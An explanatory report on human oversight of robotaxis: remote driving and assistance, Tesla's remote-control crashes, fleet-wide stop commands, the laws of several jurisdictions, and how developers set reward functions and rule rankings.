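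Remote drivers found braking the hardest part, and 11 of 19 named it as a challenge in a questionnaire. A driver in the car feels the deceleration, but a remote driver has to judge it from video, which also makes distance and speed hard to judge. Vay tries to compensate by showing the forces on screen. In a separate set of drives by 20 people, Hans and Adamy counted 558 episodes of hard braking in 2,644 km, or one every 4.7 km. When the drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, they had nearly always been going faster than 12 mph.

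Experience clearly helped, and there were few serious mistakes. But Hans works at Vay, which supported the research. The study also has no comparison group driving the same streets from inside the car, so some of the hard braking may just be how people drive in Las Vegas. The 183 interventions exclude technical failures, so they don't measure how often the video or the link failed.

Vay's drives also differ from a robotaxi rescue because the trainees controlled the car from the start of a session and knew how it had got where it was. A remote driver who connects to a stuck robotaxi has to work out which way its wheels point, what is just outside the camera view and why it stopped. Takeover times from experiments with Level 3 drivers can't be used to estimate how long this takes, because those drivers were already sitting in the car. The remote driver can usually take a minute over it, since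 the robotaxi is stationary.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote driver was in control. The first two became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its accounts of the 17 crashes it had reported by then, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* covers the third, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the federal filings on the last two.

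| Date and city | Why the remote driver took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car wouldn't move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
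| August 2026, Dallas | The car was stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | No reason given; the car was in an alley | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The first two crashes happened with an employee but no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The last three caused only property damage, and there were no passengers in either August crash. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter, still counted five crashes in late November.

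All five crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph cap. The cap probably kept the damage small, but the remote drivers still didn't have enough time or information to avoid the obstacle. Latency can't explain much of the Dallas crash, because at 0.4 mph a car moves less than 4 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. The remote driver seems more likely to have misjudged the gap on the screen. In the two faster crashes, the car would have moved nearly two metres during a half-second delay, so latency may have played a larger part.

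Remote drivers also get the hardest cases, since they take over when the ADS does not proceed on its own. Sometimes the software is too cautious and a person can see that there is plenty of room. But a car wedged between a concrete mixer and an SUV may have stopped for a good reason. Under direct remote control, the car is less able to stay out of a gap that is too narrow, unless it can still override the remote driver and brake.

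Tesla's crash reports are little evidence of how often remote takeovers end in a crash. Lambert points out that every takeover in those reports ended in a collision, but NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requires companies to report certain crashes, not every time a remote driver gets a car out of a dead end. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be a failure rate of 10%, while five in 5,000 would be 0.1%. Electrek acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla can calculate the rate, because the company doesn't disclose the number of takeovers.

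Dividing the number of crashes by the distance the fleet has driven doesn't solve the problem, because remote drivers may have covered only a tiny part of that distance. Motorhead reports nearly two million driverless miles up to September, and three of the five crashes happened in that period. The resulting rate of about one crash per 650,000 miles could therefore make crashes under remote driving seem rarer than they are.

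In two of the five crashes, Tesla left the remote driver out of the field for who was operating the car, so finding all five requires reading the written accounts. Motorhead also notes that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 had a remote driver in control. This fits the two companies' statements that they don't drive their cars remotely, but it isn't evidence that their staff would do it better than Tesla's. A fair test would compare the crash rate of Tesla's remote takeovers with what happens when a company sends someone to move the car, including the risk to everyone else while it sits in the road.

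### Stopping one car

Stopping a car remotely needs less from the network than driving it remotely, because one short message is enough. Motional's remote assistants can tell a car to stop or move elsewhere while they assess an emergency scene or an unusual road. The automated driving system (ADS) carries out the stop, as it does when a passenger or Zoox's support staff ask the car to pull over, whereas a remote driver operates the brake directly.

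Stopping at once can be more dangerous than continuing. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane just beyond the top of a hill, and the next driver, travelling at 65 mph, first sees it from 80 metres away. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, she needs 104 metres to stop, so she hits the robotaxi at about 41 mph. Level crossings and fire station exits are bad places to stop even when traffic is slow, and a remote assistant with a picture of the street may not realise what is just behind the car.

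So a stop order should normally mean "stop at the next safe place". But someone may be ordering the stop because the ADS has gone wrong, and the same ADS then has to choose the place. If it has failed to see a closed lane, it may also fail to see that the shoulder is occupied. A developer can add a simple, separate controller that only brakes in the lane. That would be a reasonable backup on a city street at 20 mph, but on the freeway it would recreate the crash in the example, so it makes sense only when letting the car continue would be worse.

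### Stopping the whole fleet

Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a bad update can put the same mistake in thousands of cars overnight. Suppose an update made 1,500 cars on the road ignore a type of red light. If 70 assistants each stopped one car every 20 seconds, they would need about seven minutes to stop them all. A single command to the whole fleet could stop them in seconds.

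But if only 2% of those cars had to stop in a traffic lane, the command would block 30 lanes at once, and the company would have to clear them with the same staff. A well-designed system would therefore offer several levels of command. The mildest would stop new bookings and let cars finish their trips, the next would send cars to the nearest safe place to park, and the strongest would halt them where they were. For a fault that affects only freeway driving, the company could keep its cars off freeways.

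An attacker who could send false commands of the strongest kind could block a city's traffic without steering any cars. Aurora argues that its trucks are protected because they have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its staff nor an outsider can take control of one on the road. This prevents the worst case, in which an attacker drives a truck into a crowd, and it is a serious argument against building remote driving at all. Leaving out remote driving doesn't by itself rule out a false order to pull over, which the software in every truck that received it might carry out safely.

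The usual defences are to encrypt messages and make both ends prove their identity. May Mobility's system also rejects commands that have expired, so an attacker can't record a genuine stop command and send it again a week later. Tesla and Waymo require their remote staff to log in with a hardware device as well as a password.

These measures are better at keeping strangers out than at stopping an employee who deliberately misuses a valid account or selects the wrong city by mistake. A company could require two people to approve the strongest fleet-wide command and limit each order to one area. The second approval would delay the command by a few seconds, which would matter if the cars were running red lights.

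An attacker could take much of a fleet out of service by blocking the mobile signal across a district, without sending a command or breaking any encryption. Motional's and Nuro's cars come to a safe stop if they lose their connection, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. A car that continued to its destination without a connection would be harder to disable this way, but the company would also be unable to stop it.

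## What human oversight does the law require?

Companies chose most of the limits on remote staff described so far, such as Tesla's 10 mph cap, but lawmakers have begun to set limits too. The legal rules differ on four matters that the driver handles in an ordinary car: whether a person must be available while the car drives, what that person may do, how quickly they must respond, and who is responsible for the driving.

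The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment in force since July 2022, an automated driving system (ADS) that complies with national law satisfies this requirement while it is driving. Each country still has to decide who, if anyone, takes over the rest of the driver's duties.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

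California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 that define remote drivers and remote assistants separately, in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A remote driver is a person outside the driver's seat who performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice so that a trip can continue, or alerts the automated driving system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, but does not drive. The assistant must also be able to give the car "revised goals and/or tasks".

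Under those last words, an assistant may do much more than answer questions. If a street is blocked, she may tell the car to wait round the corner instead, and she is still legally an assistant as long as the ADS does the driving.

The line between remote assistance and driving is less clear. The same article gives some support to Koopman's view that some remote assistants are really drivers, because it counts planning a manoeuvre as part of the dynamic driving task. On a strict reading, an assistant who draws a path for the car could be a remote driver. It is also unclear whether someone who uses Waymo's tool to move a stranded car off a freeway is driving it.

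The label matters because the two jobs have very different entry requirements. A remote driver needs a permit from the department in her own name. She must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash, and have no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. Her employer must also assess the risk of fatigue and explain how it will reduce that risk.

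A remote assistant must hold a valid driving licence and be trained and certified for each type of request they handle. The section on assistants doesn't require an individual permit, a clean driving record or a fatigue assessment. It requires companies to record where each licence was issued, but doesn't require licences from a particular state or country, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines may qualify with their local licences.

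California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these requirements from test cars to commercial services. In both cases, remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, follow instructions from first responders, and either let an emergency official move the car or make it move as the official directs. They must also be able to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there.

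A self-driving car service in California therefore needs a stop command that works even where stopping would be dangerous. The rules leave staff to decide when to use it.

The rules set no minimum number of assistants. A company must describe how it decides how many people must be available at a given time, and the department can examine that description when it considers the permit. Senate Bill 1246's duty on communications capacity will not take effect until July 2028.

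### Thirty seconds for the fire service

Since July 1, 2026, companies seeking or changing a driverless permit for cars and other light vehicles have had to certify that emergency officials can reach them quickly. They must staff a dedicated telephone line whenever a car is on a public road, and someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets an official standing beside it reach remote staff within 30 seconds.

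Officials had good reason to want a deadline after the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but it covers only the time it takes to reach a person. If a firefighter gets through in 20 seconds and the assistant then takes ten minutes to move the car, the company has still met the deadline.

The rules set no deadline for answering a car's request for assistance. A company applying for a permit must describe its response times to the department and give the average and maximum latency between car and assistant, but the rules don't cap these figures. A company with hundreds of cars waiting for an assistant could still comply with the 30-second rule by keeping a few other people free to answer the telephone.

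California also lets officials influence a whole fleet at once through emergency geofencing. An official sends a company a message identifying an area by address, junction or coordinates, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it. *Article 3.8* gives the company two minutes from receiving the message to issue that direction.

Suppose a fire breaks out and the incident commander tells the company to keep its cars away from the nearest junction. The company has two minutes to instruct its cars, but the cars don't have to have left by then. A car going 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could reach the fire before the company has to tell it to stay away. Another may be stuck between two fire engines. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company whose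 cars enter a closed zone may face permit restrictions or a suspension, depending on the circumstances.

An official who wants to use the system must also notify the company in advance. The company then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, so a fire department that waits until an earthquake to give notice will be too late.

### What happens when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule?

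Since July 1, California police officers who see a driverless car run a red light have been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer, since there is no driver to ticket. The manufacturer must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

The notice mainly gives the department evidence and a reason to request sensor data and video. Unlike an ordinary ticket, it carries no fine under the adopted section. Under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, it also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened.

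The department can then act against the permit. According to the Assembly committee, the old rules only allowed it to suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars caused a string of problems in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller area. It can also require a test driver or support staff in a car that its developer designed to run without them.

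Companies must also report vehicle immobilisations every quarter. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either at the scene or remotely. A car that waits at a dark traffic light for ten minutes and then leaves on an assistant's advice apparently doesn't count, so the reports will leave out many of the delays that a shortage of assistants can cause.

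California law is less precise about who is legally driving. Under the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 38750*, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A passenger does not become the operator by ordering the car, because *Article 3.7* specifies that a passenger may summon a vehicle and enter a destination without engaging the technology. The operator is most plausibly the company that sends the car out, though the definition doesn't name it.

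The state requires manufacturers to show that they can pay court judgments for injuries and damage, up to $5 million during testing. The ordinary law of negligence and defective products mostly determines who pays. If a remote assistant carelessly gives a wrong answer and someone is hurt, her employer would normally be liable, and the developer might be too if the software should have rejected the answer.

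Texas adopted a more direct rule in 2017, making the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) the vehicle's operator under traffic law. So if a remote assistant in Michigan gives a car in Austin a wrong answer and the car illegally passes a school bus, the assistant is not legally the driver.

### No federal rule on remote staff

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and their equipment, while the states license drivers. Neither role clearly covers remote assistants, and no federal rule specifies how many a company needs, where they may work or how fast they must respond.

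On March 31, 2026, Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance operations (Markey, 2026). His office announced the same day that he was also working on a bill to regulate where assistants work, their qualifications, latency and reporting (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA does not appear to have published a reply or opened a general investigation of remote assistance, although it has investigated particular incidents, such as the school bus violations.

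NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has moved towards guidance, which companies don't have to follow. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA staff expected to open consultations on remote assistance and on how emergency responders deal with the cars. In July the agency asked for comments on updating its wider guidance for automated driving. According to the AASHTO Journal, the association of state transport departments replied that the framework should define "oversight levels" and the conditions for expanding or restricting operations.

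NHTSA has also started work on binding requirements for the driving itself. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described a plan to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, which he hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Such tests could reduce the need for remote help by making the cars more capable. The test designers will have to decide whether a car passes if it handles a stopped school bus correctly only after a person responds to its request for help, because the result would then depend partly on who was on duty.

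Morrison also criticised cars that get in the way of first responders, who are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". But on June 26 his agency proposed to drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, which would let manufacturers leave out some of the equipment a person in the car could use to move it. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, but the standard doesn't test whether the ADS brakes at the right moment.

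A company that wants to sell or commercially run a car that doesn't meet a federal standard can apply for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now attaches operating terms to exemptions and can change them as the technology develops. NHTSA could in principle use these terms to require remote staff for one company's cars. The terms wouldn't cover Waymo's converted passenger cars, which have ordinary controls and so don't need an exemption for lacking them.

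In June, NHTSA withdrew another possible route to oversight, the voluntary AV STEP programme proposed under President Biden. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme was too weak.

Of the several bills Congress has considered, the BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved in May, has the clearest requirement for human presence. Its automated driving rules cover commercial vehicles such as trucks, and it would require a person on board automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles generally and let developers remove manual controls.

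In July, Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco Bay Area, proposed a narrower bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would set national standards to keep the cars from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). None of these bills appears to have become law, so California's 30-second rule has no national equivalent.

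### Germany's technical supervision

Germany added a remote human role to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Every vehicle with an "autonomous driving function", roughly a Level 4 system, needs a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle during operation. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

Under the Act, a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid centre line, and sends the supervisor enough data to judge the situation. The car stays where it is until the supervisor approves, so the Act in effect prescribes management by consent.

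In Germany, a supervisor can sometimes specify a different manoeuvre, but the law requires the car to check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. American companies describe this ability to reject bad advice as a feature of their own software. The check still depends on the car recognising the danger.

The German procedure probably would not have prevented the error in Austin. It requires a car to request approval when it detects that continuing would break a rule. The Waymo car's request was about whether the rule applied in the first place. After receiving an incorrect "No", a car following the German procedure could also have determined that passing was legal and needed no approval.

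The supervisor must assess a proposed manoeuvre as soon as the car signals the need, and must contact the passengers immediately when the car enters a minimal risk condition. The Act sets no deadline in seconds. It requires the car to signal early enough and to be able to stop without the supervisor's answer, which is sensible because the waiting car should already be safe. If the radio link fails, the car must also enter a minimal risk condition, in as safe a place as possible and with its hazard lights on. A stop in the fast lane of a ring road, as in Wuhan, would be hard to justify under this rule if the car could have reached an exit.

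A separate ordinance of 2022 covers approvals and operations. As issued, it required technical supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technician's qualification, as well as a driving licence. This is much stricter than California's rule for assistants. It may also be stricter than the job needs, since an engineering degree doesn't teach people how to interpret a confusing street scene on a screen.

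Under German law, if an autonomous car injures someone, the victim can claim against its keeper, usually the owner or the company running it. Keepers have long been liable whether or not they were at fault, up to a fixed maximum. The keeper must also ensure that someone carries out the technical supervision, and the insurance must cover that person. The victim therefore doesn't have to find out whether the software or the supervisor made the mistake, though the keeper and insurer may later argue about it with the manufacturer.

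Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, in force since December 1, 2025 for an initial five years. The person at the remote controls is legally the driver and needs a licence and special training. The ordinance suits a company such as Vay, but technical supervisors do not have this driving role. German law therefore distinguishes more clearly than California's definitions between approving a manoeuvre and carrying it out.

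### Britain's user-in-charge and licensed operator

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that needs an employee watching a remote screen, ready to brake, therefore fails the test, however good that employee's record is.

This rule prevents a developer from calling a car self-driving while relying on somebody to catch its mistakes. A remote assistant who waits for the car to request guidance should still be acceptable, because her job isn't to watch the car and intervene immediately.

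The Act provides for two kinds of journey. In the first, a person called the user-in-charge is in the car and in a position to control it while the system drives. She can't normally be prosecuted for how the car drives during that time, but she keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. When the system issues a transition demand, she has a set period to take over. If she doesn't take over in time, she becomes responsible for the driving again, and the car must also be able to deal safely with her failure to respond.

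The length of that period will matter because takeover times vary so widely that a period based on a typical driver would leave some people legally responsible for driving before they were ready to take over. The Act leaves the period to be set when each system is authorised instead of fixing one for all cars.

The second kind of journey, such as a robotaxi ride, has no user-in-charge. A licensed operator, which is an organisation, must oversee the journey and take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties to regulations and licence conditions, and doesn't specify how many assistants the operator needs or how fast they must answer.

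For both kinds, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the system drives. An injured person can usually claim from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Much of this scheme depends on secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward to spring 2026 a separate permit scheme for trials of taxi- and bus-like services. The early British services therefore give little evidence of how well the full licensing system will work.

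### The European Union and the United Nations

EU vehicle law mainly determines whether a type of vehicle may go on sale, while member states keep their own traffic and liability rules. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, recognises a "remote intervention operator" only where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. The regulation doesn't require remote staff if the manufacturer can prove its vehicle safe without them, but Germany, for example, would still require technical supervision on its roads.

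The regulation is firmer about what such a person may do. She can ask the ADS to stop the vehicle safely or change its itinerary. When the vehicle is stationary, she can confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes. If it has made an emergency stop, she can also ask the ADS to move it to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The ADS must continue to drive in all these cases, and she may not take over. Tesla's practice of letting staff steer its cars at up to 10 mph would not fit this role.

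Covington reports that on June 24, 2026, the United Nations' vehicle regulation forum approved a Global Technical Regulation for automated driving systems, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK. The regulation is meant to harmonise performance requirements and the ways authorities assess them. The forum also approved changes to about 90 existing regulations to cover vehicles with no driver.

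Approval doesn't make the UN regulation national law. NHTSA had asked for public comment on the draft in January, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but it would still have to write an American rule. That could take years, and the rule need not keep every provision. Such technical regulations also leave the licensing of remote staff and liability for crashes largely to each country.

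### Does the EU AI Act require a human overseer in a car?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. These requirements also seem like a good specification for the screen used by a self-driving car's remote assistant.

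But the article doesn't apply directly to self-driving cars. Vehicles belong to a group of products with their own EU approval laws, listed in Section B of the Act's first annex. Article 2 exempts AI safety components in those products from most of the Act, including Article 14. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle approval laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future rules on such components.

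Article 14 can therefore shape a later vehicle regulation, but a carmaker doesn't breach it by selling a car without a stop button. The Commission has some freedom in how it takes the article into account. It would need that freedom because nobody can review each of the ten trajectories a car computes every second, whereas a person handling a loan application can take a day to think and can disregard a program's advice.

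The article can apply directly to other AI on the road. If a city uses an AI system as a safety component in managing road traffic, for example to control signals, the Act can classify that system as high-risk. The Act could then require human oversight of the signals at a junction but not of a robotaxi crossing it.

A different EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, expressly treats software as a product. Member states must apply it to products sold from December 9, 2026. The directive makes it easier to claim against a developer for a defect in the ADS, without having to prove that a particular engineer was careless.

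### China's remote safety staff

In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued national trial guidelines for automated vehicles in public transport. A fully automated taxi may operate with a remote safety officer instead of one on board, but only in a designated area and with the city government's agreement. The guidelines call for at least one remote officer for every three cars.

A limit on the number of cars per assistant indirectly limits waiting times. If one assistant covers three cars, all three need help at once and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last car waits 40 seconds. With Waymo's February ratio of about 43 cars to one assistant, the last would wait 14 minutes. Regulators have since relaxed the Chinese ratio. A ratio offers no protection when the network fails, but the draft national standard completed after the Wuhan outage addresses that problem.

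Cities set many of the other rules. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation holds the driver responsible for traffic violations and crashes if the car has a driver. If a fully automated car without a driver is at fault, the owner or manager is liable first, and can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. As in Germany, the victim has someone to claim against before anyone has worked out what went wrong in the software.

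### The rules side by side

The table covers cars and passenger services. "No fixed time" means the main legal text specifies no number of seconds, though a permit or licence may set one.

| Jurisdiction | Must a person be available? | What may that person do? | How quickly must they respond? | Who answers for the driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless cars | Yes, for emergency officials, whenever a car is on the road | Assistant: advise, give new goals, stop the car. Remote driver: drive it | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials; no fixed time for the car's questions | Whoever causes the technology to engage, most plausibly the company |
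| US federal law | No general requirement | No general rule | No general rule | Manufacturer for safety defects; otherwise state law |
| Germany, autonomous vehicles | Yes, as technical supervision | Approve or specify manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle | As soon as the car signals; no fixed time | Keeper, even without fault |
| Germany, remote driving | Yes, at the controls throughout | Drive | Continuously | Remote driver and keeper |
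| Britain, with a user-in-charge | Yes, in the car | Take over | Within the period set for that system | Authorised entity, then the user if she takes over or the period ends |
| Britain, without a user-in-charge | A licensed operator must oversee the journey | Depends on regulations and the licence | No fixed time in the Act | Authorised entity for the driving, operator for its oversight |
| EU vehicle approval | Only if the safety concept includes one | Confirm manoeuvres at a standstill, request a stop, change the itinerary | No fixed time | Mostly national law; producer for defects |
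| China, robotaxis | Yes, on board or remotely | Depends partly on local rules | At least one person per three cars in the 2023 guidelines, later relaxed | Local rules; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager first |

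## Who decides what the car aims for and what it may not do?

Traffic law requires a car to stop at a red light, but it does not specify how long the car should wait behind a delivery van or how much room beyond the minimum it should give a cyclist. Someone, usually the developer, has to decide these things before the car can drive.

### Goals, trade-offs and constraints

On the ride to the railway station, the passenger's destination is the car's goal. How long the car waits behind the van is a trade-off between her time and other people's safety. The speed limit is a constraint, which the car may not break just because she is late.

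| Decision | Example | Who normally makes it | Who can change it during the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the station | Passenger, from the destinations on offer | Passenger, remote staff, emergency officials |
| Trade-off | Wait behind the van or pass it | Developer | Almost nobody in a robotaxi; in some cars, a driver who picks a driving style |
| Constraint | Keep to the speed limit, stay inside the service area | Lawmakers and regulators, with extra limits from the developer and service company | Police, emergency officials, service company |

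A passenger can choose a destination only within the area that the regulator permits and the company serves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where Waymo may drive in the state. Until November 21, 2025, the permitted area covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. When the DMV enlarged the area, Waymo gave no date for serving the new parts, so people living there could not yet use it to get home.

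Other people can also replace the goal mid-trip. Tesla's remote staff can change a destination, California requires remote assistants to be able to give a car revised goals, and the state's emergency officials can order cars out of an area. During the San Francisco blackout, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo then directed its cars there to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves.

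A police officer can override a constraint on the spot by waving a car through a red light. The software has to recognise the gesture and then judge whether the person making it has any authority. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if that person isn't a police officer. A human driver would probably look for a uniform or a crashed car, and would sometimes get it wrong too.

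Outsiders have the least say over trade-offs. A passenger knows the destination and a regulator knows the speed limit, but neither can look up how many seconds the car will add to a trip to avoid a small risk.

### How the developer's choices get into the car

A conventional planner encodes trade-offs as explicit weights, like those in the van example, but the same preferences enter a learned planner less visibly.

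Developers influence a car's aims and limits when they choose its training data. Suppose that 60 of every 100 recorded drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the street is empty. A model trained to imitate all 100 will probably learn to roll through too. If the developer deletes those 60 recordings, the model will probably learn to stop. Either way, someone at the company has chosen between the law and local custom, though they may have thought of it as cleaning up data.

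Maps can also contain decisions about where the car may stop, which lanes it may use and how fast it may go. If a council lowers a limit from 50 to 30 km/h and nobody updates the map, a car that relies on it will still treat 50 km/h as the limit and will speed.

The developer must then decide when the software is good enough to release. Test-driving the car until the evidence is conclusive would take too long. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate of fatal crashes at about one per million hours of human driving, which is 30 million miles at 30 mph. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software would in principle mean starting again.

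Companies therefore rely heavily on simulations and selected scenarios, and somebody has to choose the scenarios and the pass mark. An update that makes the car creep towards people on a crossing without touching them would pass a test that counts only collisions, but would fail one that also counts how often pedestrians step back.

### What researchers found in published reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a formula called the reward function sets the rewards and penalties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 academic papers on driving and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers who designed them.

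Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could work out the scores, seven scored the crashing car higher.

A scoring formula can easily reward an outcome its designer didn't want. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and loses four for a crash. Crashing halfway through a 10 km trip then scores 5 − 4 = 1, which is higher than the 0 it would score for staying parked.

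Raising the penalty to 100 points fixes that comparison, since the crash now scores −95. But a car that crashes once every 100 km still scores the same as one that never moves, because each crash cancels the 100 points it earned since the last one. The designer would need a penalty of a million points to demand a million kilometres per crash. Any penalty implies some acceptable crash rate, whether or not the designer has worked it out.

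Knox and colleagues calculated the highest crash rate allowed by each of nine published reward functions. Even the strictest allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so road standards don't apply to it.

In 13 of the 19 papers, the car earned rewards not only for results but also for habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage the car from moving over when a pedestrian beside it starts behaving unpredictably, even though moving over would be the right thing to do.

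All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error. They trained a car, looked at how it drove, adjusted the numbers and tried again until they were satisfied. This can produce decent driving in the test without anyone having decided how much risk is acceptable. Nobody knows how well the numbers work outside the test.

A low crash penalty can be reasonable early in training, when a car crashes constantly and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

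These were research projects, and cars on the road go through far more testing, so they may not have the same flaws. But companies face the same difficulty in deciding what belongs in the reward function. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with an interest in how a car drives. They found no established way to measure how well a reward function serves all these groups. If the designer leaves an outcome out, the function gives it no weight, so a car whose function has no term for comfort may throw its passengers about to save a second.

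### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

If a car's goals are weighted against each other, a long enough delay can outweigh any risk. Some developers have tried to avoid this by ranking the rules instead. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at nuTonomy, which later became part of Motional.

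Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. A rule for a 45 km/h limit could count the seconds the car spends above 45. When one rule ranks above another, no improvement on the lower rule can make up for a worse result on the higher one. If an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way round it crosses a double line, the car crosses the line because avoiding a collision ranks higher. If crossing were banned outright, the planner would have no permitted way to avoid the crash.

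The order of the rules greatly affects what the car does. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both coming slowly towards the car. A collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook ranked collisions as worse if the car was at fault, the planner kept the car in its lane, and it hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. The impact was faster, but the car was not at fault.

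Censi and colleagues concluded that engineers shouldn't make choices like this. They wanted a public debate, followed by national or global regulations that would set the priorities on safety and liability and leave the rest to manufacturers. Their cars used about 15 rules at the time. They estimated that about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, would be needed to cover Massachusetts or Singapore completely.

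Some of the lower-ranked rules can be learned from data. A car could learn from local drivers how much room to leave beside a parked vehicle, while the higher-ranked safety rules stay fixed. But ranking the rules doesn't remove the need to set difficult thresholds. If the top rule forbade any risk of collision, the car would never leave the kerb, so somebody still has to decide what level of risk to treat as zero.

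Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving technology company Mobileye, tries to turn the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas. It starts from five rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. The first becomes a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

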